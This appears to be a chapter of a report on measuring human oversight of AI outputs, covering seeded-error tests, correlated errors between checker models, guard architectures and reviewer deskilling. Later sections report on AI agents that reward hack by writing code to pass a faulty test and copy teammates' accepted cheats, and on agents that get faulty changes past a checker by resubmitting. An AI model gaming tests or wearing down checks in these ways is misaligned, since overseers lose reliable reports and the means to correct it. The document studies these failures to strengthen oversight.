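Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the obstacle, and half came within one second of a collision. None of the 19 manual drivers hit it or came that close. All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Many manual drivers slowed down when they first saw the obstacle, 5 to 10 seconds before they would have reached it, but most Autopilot drivers waited for the car to deal with it or warn them. Following distance may explain part of the difference, because Autopilot was on its closest setting and the manual drivers chose their own gap.

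The manual group showed that ordinary drivers could handle the situation. Without it, a critic could have said nobody would have avoided the obstacle. Its 19 successes give a lower bound of about 85% on the success rate, compared with about 66% for the 17 successes out of 20 with Autopilot.

Autopilot failed the test because Wiggerich had decided beforehand that every driver must avoid a collision. The difference in collisions between the two groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.079), so Autopilot would have passed on this measure if the rule had been that a system passes unless it is significantly worse than manual driving. A carmaker could have made passing under that rule even easier by testing fewer people. *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* (Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues, 2021) recommends a non-inferiority test, which requires the developer to show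 that the result is no more than a small margin worse than a fixed threshold. A small sample makes that harder to show.

Another of Wiggerich's criteria shows how one outlier can make an average misleading. At their closest approach, the drivers in each group had to average more than one second from the obstacle. The Autopilot group passed with 1.26 seconds, but its average would have been just under one second without one driver who stayed 6.3 seconds away.

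### A test for AI-drafted notes

A clinic can adapt this procedure to doctors who review an AI scribe's notes. Suppose the scribe's developer wants credit for the doctors' review. The clinic's parent company picks 61 doctors at random from its whole staff, because volunteers might be unusually careful. Westerhuis and colleagues give similar advice for driving tests, where results may depend on how skilled the participants are. Each doctor signs about 20 notes a day, or about 400 over the four-week test.

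Before the test, engineers should confirm that a doctor's correction takes effect. The international technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene. The system must show its state to the controller, and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A scribe with a clear display and a working edit button could meet both conditions even if no doctor ever noticed an error. But if an edit changes the note and leaves the old dose in the prescription, the catch rate for that dose is zero, however attentive the doctors are. ISO/IEC also tell designers to consider the time and other resources an intervention takes, and any irreversible side effects.

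Auditors then compare several hundred recorded visits with the scribe's notes and list the errors they find. Suppose they choose three types to test: a wrong dose, an examination finding that the scribe invented, and a missing drug allergy. They prepare many examples of each type, because if all 61 doctors saw the same wrong dose, the test would mostly measure how easy that one dose is to spot. Before seeing any results, they rate how much harm each example could do.

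Software inserts one error of each type into each doctor's notes at random times. If the scribe already makes a serious error in 2% of notes, adding these three errors to 400 notes raises the rate to 2.75%, which gives the doctors little reason to become more alert. A test that put the same three errors into ten notes would take only half a working day, but it would measure how well doctors search for errors they have begun to expect.

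The doctors have agreed that the clinic may test their review during the year, but they don't know when or how. They keep their normal appointments and deadlines, because if they had an extra hour for paperwork, the test would measure what they can catch with that hour rather than in their usual work.

For each seeded error, the clinic records whether the doctor corrected it and when. It also checks a sample of the doctors' other edits against the recordings to find false overrides. The formula for driver tests also applies here. If auditors check 332 correct outputs and find no false overrides, they can be 95% confident that the false override rate is below 0.9%. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, checking does more good than harm when the false override rate is below about that level.

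The results might look like this:

| Seeded error | Possible harm | Caught | Share caught | Lower bound, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Severe | 59 of 61 | 97% | 90% |
| Invented examination finding | Moderate | 55 of 61 | 90% | 82% |
| Missing allergy | Severe | 37 of 61 | 61% | 49% |

The doctors caught 151 of the 183 errors, or 83%. Reporting only this overall rate would hide that they overlooked about two in five of the missing allergies. The rate would also change if the clinic seeded the three types of error in different proportions.

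Timing can also change the result. Suppose five of the 59 dose corrections came after the pharmacy would normally have filled the prescription. Those corrections were too late to count as catches, so the doctors caught only 54 of 61, and the lower bound drops from 90% to about 80%.

### Doctors without the AI

The clinic also needs a comparison group, like Wiggerich's manual drivers. For some randomly chosen visits, doctors write the note themselves, and auditors check it against the recording. This shows how often doctors would leave out an allergy without help from software.

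Suppose doctors leave the allergy out of 2% of the notes they write themselves. If the scribe omits it from 1% of notes and doctors restore it in 61% of those, about 0.4% of the final notes lack the allergy. The clinic is then better off with the scribe, even though the doctors' review is weak. That would be a good reason to use the scribe, but it wouldn't justify claiming a high catch rate in the safety case.

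The comparison can also help explain a low catch rate. If doctors rarely forget an allergy when they write their own notes but often fail to notice when a draft omits one, the draft is probably making them less careful. The clinic could then try having them list the patient's allergies before they open the draft.

### Why not just ask the reviewers?

A questionnaire would take much less work than seeding errors, but people's sense of control can be a poor guide to how well they perform. Researchers on meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep real influence over automated systems and responsibility for them, have begun to compare people's sense of control with their performance. They hold that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that responsibility for its behavior should be traceable to at least one of them.

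George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator. On each automated drive, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away. After each drive, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control. The researchers expected faster reactions to go with higher ratings, but faster reactions went with lower ratings. The sample was small and consisted of students and researchers, so the finding may not hold for other drivers. It is still a reason not to accept someone's report of feeling in control as evidence that they would have acted in time.

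Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people miss errors. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to measure whether drivers misunderstand what their car's automation is doing, and concludes that no single method is enough. A slow reaction may come from confusion, tiredness or inattention, and survey answers depend on how people interpret the questions. A clinic could likewise count the catches first and then interview the doctors who missed an error. One doctor may not have read the note, and would need more time. Another may have read it but assumed that the scribe had heard something she hadn't, and would need a way to replay the recording.

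### How the result can mislead

The lower bound allows for bad luck in choosing the sample, but not for differences between the test and real work. Tests of human checking can differ from real work in several ways.

Errors may be more common in the test than in practice. Naito argues that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which implies that such a test will overestimate the catch rate. Westerhuis and colleagues note that drivers tend to forget a system's limits as they grow confident with it, and recommend testing how drivers react to infrequent dangers. The drivers in Wiggerich's study had only 30 minutes to get used to Autopilot, and people who have used it without trouble for a year might do worse.

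Testing at realistic error rates takes longer as the AI improves. Suppose a new scribe makes a serious error in 0.1% of notes, and the clinic doesn't want seeded errors to more than double that rate. Each doctor can then receive one seeded error per 1,000 notes, or one every ten weeks. Testing three types of error takes 30 weeks, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The clinic could involve more doctors, or accept a higher rate of seeded errors and treat the measured catch rate as a best case.

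Repeated trials by one person are not independent. Each of George and colleagues' drivers completed eight automated drives, for a total of 192. But a slow driver is likely to be slow every time, so the 192 drives say less about drivers in general than 192 different people would. The researchers allowed for this by giving each driver a separate baseline in their statistical model. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is:

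effective number = total observations ÷ (1 + (observations per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). If 30 doctors each check ten seeded errors and the correlation is 0.2, the 300 results give about as much information as 107 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they give only as much as 30. People also learn what to expect when a test is repeated. The drivers in the simulator had read a warning that the automation might fail, and after a few drives they had good reason to believe it. Wiggerich avoided both problems by surprising each driver only once.

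Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. An auditor who invents a wrong dose may choose one that looks wrong, whereas the scribe's real mistakes tend to fit the rest of the note. Seeding errors copied from the audit helps, but the clinic should also check a sample of notes for the scribe's own errors and count how many the doctors corrected. If the doctors caught 97% of the seeded wrong doses but only 80% of the real ones, the clinic should rely on the 80% figure.

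Measuring a catch rate from real errors alone would take a clinic a lot of work. To find 61 errors, auditors would have to check about 3,050 notes against recordings at an error rate of 2%, or about 61,000 at 0.1%. They would also miss some of the subtle errors that the doctors missed, which would make the catch rate look too high. The clinic already knows that seeded errors are there, so auditors don't have to find them.

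People may try harder when they know that someone is testing them. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW study in which 20 drivers used a simulated hands-free system on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained safety driver in the passenger seat. The safety driver made the car drift out of its lane twice, once with a warning and once without, and all 20 drivers steered back both times. Several said in interviews afterward that the system was responsible for the driving or that they didn't have to monitor it constantly. Yet they had watched the road with the safety driver beside them, and it is hard to know whether they would have done so alone.

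Researchers can also make a test easier by choosing when the error happens. Witt and colleagues triggered the drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was close, so their result supports a controllability of about 86% for attentive drivers. If drivers are inattentive a fifth of the time and never recover during that time, the overall rate can't exceed 80%. A clinic would make the same mistake if it seeded errors only in morning notes and not in those that doctors sign at nine in the evening.

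### Seeding errors where people could get hurt

These restrictions were reasonable because BMW's drivers were on a public road. A safety driver stood ready to brake or steer, and the car always drifted toward an empty shoulder. Some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver had to help steady the car.

A clinic that seeds errors in real notes needs a similar safeguard. For example, the software could keep a correct copy of each note and send only that copy to the pharmacy. But the software can fail too. In the example above, the doctors missed 32 seeded errors. If the software has a 1% chance of failing to remove each one, the chance that at least one reaches a patient's record or prescription is about 27%. That is too high for a dangerous dose, so a pharmacist with a list of the seeded errors should check as well.

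The clinic could test the most dangerous errors on recorded or simulated visits instead. This puts no patient at risk, but the doctors will know the visit isn't theirs and can't draw on their memory of the patient. A software company has an easier choice, because it can plant a fault in a real code change and block that change from release until someone removes the fault.

Secret tests can also involve deceiving the people tested. Wiggerich's drivers signed a consent form but were told a false story about the purpose of the drive. Doctors who discover that their employer has been planting errors may feel tricked and may start to treat every odd sentence as a test. Getting general consent in advance, explaining the test afterward and promising not to punish individuals should reduce the resentment. That promise also helps keep the result accurate, since doctors who fear for their jobs will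 review more carefully when they suspect a test.

### How much credit to give

A safety case should count human review at the lower bound of the measured catch rate, separately for each type of error:

allowed AI error rate = acceptable rate of uncaught errors ÷ (1 − lower bound)

Suppose a clinic can accept ten uncaught errors of one type in 10,000 notes, or 0.1%. The table shows how often the scribe can make that error without exceeding this limit. It also shows how many grades lower the required rigor could be because of the review, under a scheme like the car standard's, where one grade corresponds to roughly a tenfold change in risk.

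| Test result | Lower bound | Allowed AI error rate | Grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0.1% | None |
| 37 of 61 caught | 49% | 0.2% | None |
| 55 of 61 caught | 82% | 0.5% | None |
| 59 of 61 caught | 90% | 1% | One |
| 299 of 299 caught | 99% | 10% | Two |

If the developer has run no test, the lower bound on the catch rate is zero and the developer gets no credit, which matches the strict view of human checking. A good test justifies the reduction in rigor that controllability is supposed to allow, but a small test justifies very little. In the Seoul study, five of six physicians removed the invented splint, which gives a lower bound of only about 42%.

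Untested error types get no credit, and neither do corrections that come too late. Errors that reviewers introduce by wrongly overriding the AI count toward the acceptable error rate. The credit applies only to the AI version and working conditions tested, and it needs renewing as reviewers' skills change.

A developer who tests many error types may pass some of them by luck. If reviewers catch exactly 90% of each of ten types, the chance that at least one type passes a 90% test is about 40%. Westerhuis and colleagues suggest that the usual 5% risk of approving an unsafe system may be too high for road safety, and that 1% or even 0.1% may be better. To show a 90% catch rate when everyone tested catches the error, a tester would need 44 people at 1% risk or 66 at 0.1%, instead of 29 at 5%. The extra people are worth recruiting for errors that could kill a patient.

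Flaws in the test matter most when the claimed catch rate is high. If a test measures a catch rate of 99% and the true rate is 97%, three times as many errors get through as the developer expected. A developer who claims 99% should therefore have to show that reviewers catch the AI's own errors as often as the seeded ones, under normal deadlines and at a realistic error rate.

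## Whether software can be the checker

If reviewers have time for only 400 of 600 code changes, a company can have software check the rest. The checker might be a set of tests, a fixed limit on what the AI may do, or a second AI model. Engineers who want to use less rigorous assurance for the AI because of this checker need to know how reliable the checker is and whether it fails on the same cases as the AI.

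### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262, the car safety standard, allows decomposition, in which engineers split a safety requirement between redundant parts and build each part to a lower grade than the hazard calls for. In *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018) score the grades as 0 for ordinary quality management (QM), 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. The parts' scores must add up to at least the hazard's score.

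In their example, a car's rear wheels lose braking if the main battery and the auxiliary battery both fail. The hazard is graded C (3), so engineers can build one battery to grade A (1) and the other to grade B (2). For a hazard graded D, they have these options:

| Way to meet grade D | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| One part at D | 50 |
| Two parts at B | 40 |
| One part at C and one at A | 50 |
| One part at D and one at QM | 50 |

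The costs are a rough guide based on experience. Adding grades works much like multiplying probabilities. If each grade stands for a tenfold reduction in risk, two parts at B each reduce it a hundredfold. Together they reduce it ten-thousandfold, as much as one part at D.

That reasoning doesn't hold if one cause can make both parts fail. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the parts aren't sufficiently independent, both keep the original grade.

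The last row of the table matters most for AI. Under it, engineers can build an AI with ordinary quality processes, provided that a separate checker meets grade D. Decomposition saves no money on these figures, but engineers may not know how to build a neural network to grade D at any price. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no way other than decomposition to lower the grade of a machine-learning component once engineers have analyzed the hazards. Decomposition moves the demanding work from the AI to the checker, so it helps only if the checker is easier to assure.

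### When both checks miss the same error

As with two people confirming a face match, two checks that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the cases in between:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

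Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each check misses. For two checks that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between their misses | Errors both miss | Improvement from the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the errors that get past both checks. The increase is proportionally larger when the checks are better. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000, but with a correlation of 0.1 they would miss about 11 in 10,000.

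The same formula applies to an AI and its checker. Suppose an AI answers 10% of questions wrongly, and a second model would also get 10% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the second model disagrees with 90% of the AI's wrong answers. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, it disagrees with only 63%. A developer who tested the second model alone and claimed a 90% catch rate would then let through almost four times as many errors as expected.

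### A guard around an untrusted AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that engineers treat an AI as an untrusted component and put a guard around it. The guard checks what the AI is about to do and blocks anything unsafe. They base the safety argument on the guard because nobody understands the AI's inner workings well enough to vouch for the AI itself.

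Engineers can build the checker from conventional software, which they know how to assure. For example, a geofence compares a drone's position with a map and stops the drone from leaving a permitted area. It works whatever mistake the AI pilot makes. But the drone can still hit someone inside the area, and if the pilot and the geofence rely on the same satellite receiver, a fault in it can make both fail at once.

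Other guards need AI themselves. An emergency braking system has to recognize pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning. For such cases, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) allows a guard built from a different AI, but calls for such checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A company that already uses the best available model may have no better one to check it with. It could still meet the reliability condition on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

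A guard also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks the AI. A clinic can hold back a suspicious note until a doctor rewrites it, but a driverless car can't switch off its steering, so its designers need a backup that can bring the car to a stop.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest surrounding an AI agent with several kinds of control, including supervisory models, conventional software and independent verifiers. Depending on the results, the system can allow an action, request a new plan or refer the decision to a person. They describe such controls as "partially independent", so a developer can't calculate their combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

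### What different checkers can establish

Suppose again that a patient takes 145 mg of a drug and an AI scribe writes 160 mg.

| Checker | What it can establish | Would it catch the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program has a stated property for every input, if the assumptions hold | Only if the property covers what the patient actually takes |
| Type check | Data has the right form, such as a number with a unit | No, because both doses have the right form |
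| Tests before release | The scribe gets the tested cases right | No, though they may show that it often mishears numbers |
| Rule-based limit | A value stays within a set range | Only if the maximum is below 160 mg |
| Second model | The note seems to match the recording | Perhaps, unless it mishears the same word |

Proofs, type checks and limits work well for narrow properties but check nothing else. A programmer could prove that the clinic's software never sends the pharmacy a dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. But the proof depends on its premises, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress. If the weight on file is wrong, the software can send an overdose without violating the proven property.

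A second model can look for almost any kind of mistake, including a missing allergy or a plan that doesn't suit the patient. But nobody can guarantee that it will find one.

The best checker for this dose may be a short program that compares the note with the pharmacy record. The program needs no intelligence, because the record is a separate source of facts. It would raise a false alarm whenever the doctor had changed the dose that day, but the doctor could dismiss it in seconds.

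A software checker should reduce what a developer has to prove only for the errors the checker covers. A maximum dose of 200 mg would stop a slip to 1,450 mg, so the developer could do less to prove that the scribe never makes tenfold errors. The developer would still have to do just as much to address smaller errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap by having 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, reading each judgment from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the judgments it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of these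 shared mistakes, so a more accurate checker would often help more than one from a different family. For very accurate checkers, the formula implies that a different family would help more, because nearly all their shared misses come from correlation.

Adding more models helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

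A company might accept an answer when all nine models agree and send the rest to people. In Kohli's test, the models agreed on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. People would have had to read the other 681 items. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may share fewer errors on tasks with clear answers.

But models also fail together in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). That was more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. A developer who relies on several checkers therefore has to test them all together, because testing them in pairs can miss a weakness they all share.

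*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 70% of the time. The paper raises the possibility that faulty questions explain some of this overlap.

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than AI models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If people's errors also overlap little with an AI's, a person could be a better checker than a second model, even if the person is less accurate.

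Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. A second model that is also wrong 10% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, would disagree with 45% of the AI's errors. A person who is wrong 20% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the AI's, would disagree with 68%. She would also dispute more correct answers, and she would catch fewer of the AI's errors if its answer influenced her own.

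### Checkers that trust other tools

Two checks can also fail together because one relies on the other. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that look for security flaws in code using a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one, and ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

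The models sometimes received false notes from the analyzer. A false assurance described a missing safety check as present, and a false alarm described an existing check as missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it.

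The models seem to have looked for a check when a note described it as missing, but often trusted notes that described one as present. One model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the mistake when it looked.

Liu and Gao used this result to design a remedy. One call to the model verifies the analyzer's claims, and another audits the code with the refuted claims marked. In a test on new code, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by only half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions had at first looked even better, but the benefit mostly disappeared on new code. A company that tries many prompts should therefore measure the best one's catch rate again on errors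 that weren't used to choose it.

These auditors also raised many false alarms. Without notes, one configuration detected 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. The study didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which may do better.

### When a faulty check encourages cheating

A faulty checker can also make the AI's behavior worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

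Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work, which listed any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the formula for uncaught errors, the AI's error rate and the catch rate are separate numbers, but here a gap in the checking raised the error rate.

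Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. A reviewer this good would keep almost all of the new cheats out of the finished program, but the developer couldn't claim that rejecting cheats had made the agents honest. The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

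Agents can also get past a checker by trying again. Suppose a checker catches 90% of faulty changes, and after each rejection the agent fixes the fault half the time and otherwise submits a new faulty version. Of 100 faulty changes, 10 pass on the first try. Of the 90 rejected, 45 come back faulty, and four or five of those pass. If the agent keeps trying, about 18 eventually get through. A developer should therefore measure how many errors remain after the agent has finished revising. Some newer models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

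### The case for automated checkers

Defenders of automated checking can reply that people have many of these weaknesses too, and that software doesn't get tired. It can read the last of the 600 changes as carefully as the first, and it works the same way at every hospital that installs the same version.

Software is also much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that a checker catches at least 99.9% of a type of error, a developer has to seed 2,995 different errors, and the checker has to catch them all. A clinic could hardly run that test on doctors, but a developer could run it on software overnight, without risk to patients, and repeat it after every update.

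Automated checkers can also make human review easier. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a checker flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs. Reviewers then read 585 outputs instead of 10,000, and about 15% of those contain an error instead of 1%, which gives reviewers a better reason to stay alert. If they catch 90% of the flagged errors, the combined catch rate is 81%. This is below the rate for careful reviewers who read everything and catch 90%, but above the rate for rushed reviewers who catch half.

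Nobody would read the ten errors that the checker failed to flag. The company should have people review a random sample of the outputs that passed, without telling them the checker's verdict. If they keep finding the same kind of error, the checker is routinely missing it, and the AI needs as much assurance against that error as if nothing checked for it.

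## Whether a measured catch rate lasts

Suppose a clinic's doctors catch 59 of 61 wrong doses in a test, and the AI scribe's developer gets credit for a 90% catch rate. A year later, the doctors may be out of practice or read the notes less closely, and the developer may have replaced the model. The catch rate could fall a long way before anyone noticed, because nobody sees the errors that reviewers miss.

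### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

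Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The software ran on some days and not on others. In examinations without it, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) in the three months or so before it arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

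If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed growths in about a fifth of the people in whom they would previously have found one. Even on days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance.

However, the patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for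 inspection time because they had no data on it. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were too rare to show whether the decline affected dangerous growths.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors accustomed to AI became less motivated and focused without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.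 Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

Two later studies found no clear decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. But given the uncertainty in the data, the experienced doctors' rate could have dropped to about 23%, a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

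The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI before the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that uses AI every week, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be using it.

A Japanese center that put AI in half of its examination rooms seems closer to the Polish case. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,712 patients there over three years and found that detection without AI held up. But doctors may have improved with experience over those years, which could hide some loss of skill.

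Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large such effects are or how long they last. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will keep their skills, and long experience may not prevent the loss. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying performance better than total flight experience did.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

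Gan and Gan model what happens when people review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. They use "verification capacity" to mean people's ability to detect a particular kind of error without that checker. Their model adds up the evidence from three sources:

d′² = B + K + G

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d′ | How well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work |
| B | Evidence that people can use without special training |
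| K | What the reviewers' specialist skill adds |
| G | What the automated checker adds (zero when it is down) |
| q | The share of K that survives each period without new practice or training |
| L | Lead time: how many periods pass before newly started training takes effect |

d′ is calculated from test results as z(share of errors detected) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, a d′ of 1.645 means they detect 50% of errors, and a d′ of 2.926 means they detect 90%.

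In this model, each extra unit of evidence usually helps less than the one before. Reviewers with B = 0.25 and K = 2.46 detect half of all errors unaided. If training raises their K by one unit, they detect about 111 more errors per 1,000 when the checker is down, about 67 more with a weak checker running (G = 2.25), and only one more with a strong one (G = 16). A manager who looks at everyday results with the strong checker running will therefore see almost no benefit from the training.

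Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that weigh the cost of practice and training against the full harm from missed errors. Each settles on the skill level that minimizes its combined cost and harm, and then its checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
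| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The numbers come from made-up inputs, so they don't predict what a real organization would do, but they show that skill can decline even if managers are neither careless nor short-sighted. Over a long period, the organization with the strong checker misses an average of 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. But when their checkers fail, the first organization misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. The long-run average is a poor guide if errors become more common when the checker is down, for example because a software update both breaks the checker and introduces faults.

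### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organization can instead set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must detect even when the checker fails. The skill this requires is K* = d′² − B, where d′ is the value needed to detect that share at a given false-alarm rate. Detecting 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.926, so with B = 0.25, K* is about 8.31.

They need more than that at the start, because skill keeps fading until new training takes effect. If no training is already under way, the reserve has to be at least:

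K at the start = K* ÷ q^(L − 1)

Suppose a clinic's doctors lose 10% of their reviewing skill each month (q = 0.9), and training that begins when the checker fails takes four months to help (L = 4). Until then, the doctors must rely on their existing skill, in the month of the failure and the next three. The clinic needs K = 8.31 ÷ 0.9³, or about 11.4, which means its doctors must detect about 96% of errors unaided when the failure begins. If they detected exactly 90% at the start, they would detect only about 81% in the fourth month.

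The clinic needs a smaller reserve if trainees are about to qualify, if checking by hand restores skill quickly, or if it can stop using the scribe until the checker is back. It can also accept more false alarms, which lowers K* from 8.31 to 4.26 at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

The model is limited because it assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence, and because some tools make expert judgment more valuable instead of replacing it. Nobody has yet measured q for people who review AI output, so a clinic would have to estimate it by testing its doctors repeatedly.

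### When good results lead to less scrutiny

Reviewers can keep their skill and still catch fewer errors because they, or their managers, have come to trust the AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how this could happen gradually at an AI company. Teams first use a model for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. When it does well, they give it more freedom and check it less. They then give it tasks that senior engineers used to do, with close oversight at first and less later. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, or runs large parts of the company's AI research, and the staff no longer understand the work well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

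This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions. The reviewers call such scenarios "highly plausible" without robust oversight, and note that even industries with decades of experience managing serious hazards drift in this way. They give no measurement of the drift, but each step in their scenario would look reasonable to the people taking it.

One reason a measured catch rate may not last is that good review makes the AI look safer than it is. Suppose a coding agent makes ten serious errors a quarter, and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that none gets through is about 35%. After such a quarter, a manager might conclude that the agent no longer needs careful review, although careful review is why nothing went wrong. If she cuts review time and the catch rate drops to 50%, an average of five errors a quarter will get through instead of one.

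Before reducing review, a company should therefore look at how many errors the AI made before anyone corrected them. A fall in corrections is not enough to justify less review, because reviewers also make fewer corrections when they stop reading carefully. Auditors can tell whether the AI is making fewer errors or reviewers are missing more of them by checking a sample of the AI's original outputs.

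### When a new model discloses less

A new version of the AI can suddenly lower the catch rate, either because its remaining errors are harder to spot or because it gives reviewers fewer clues.

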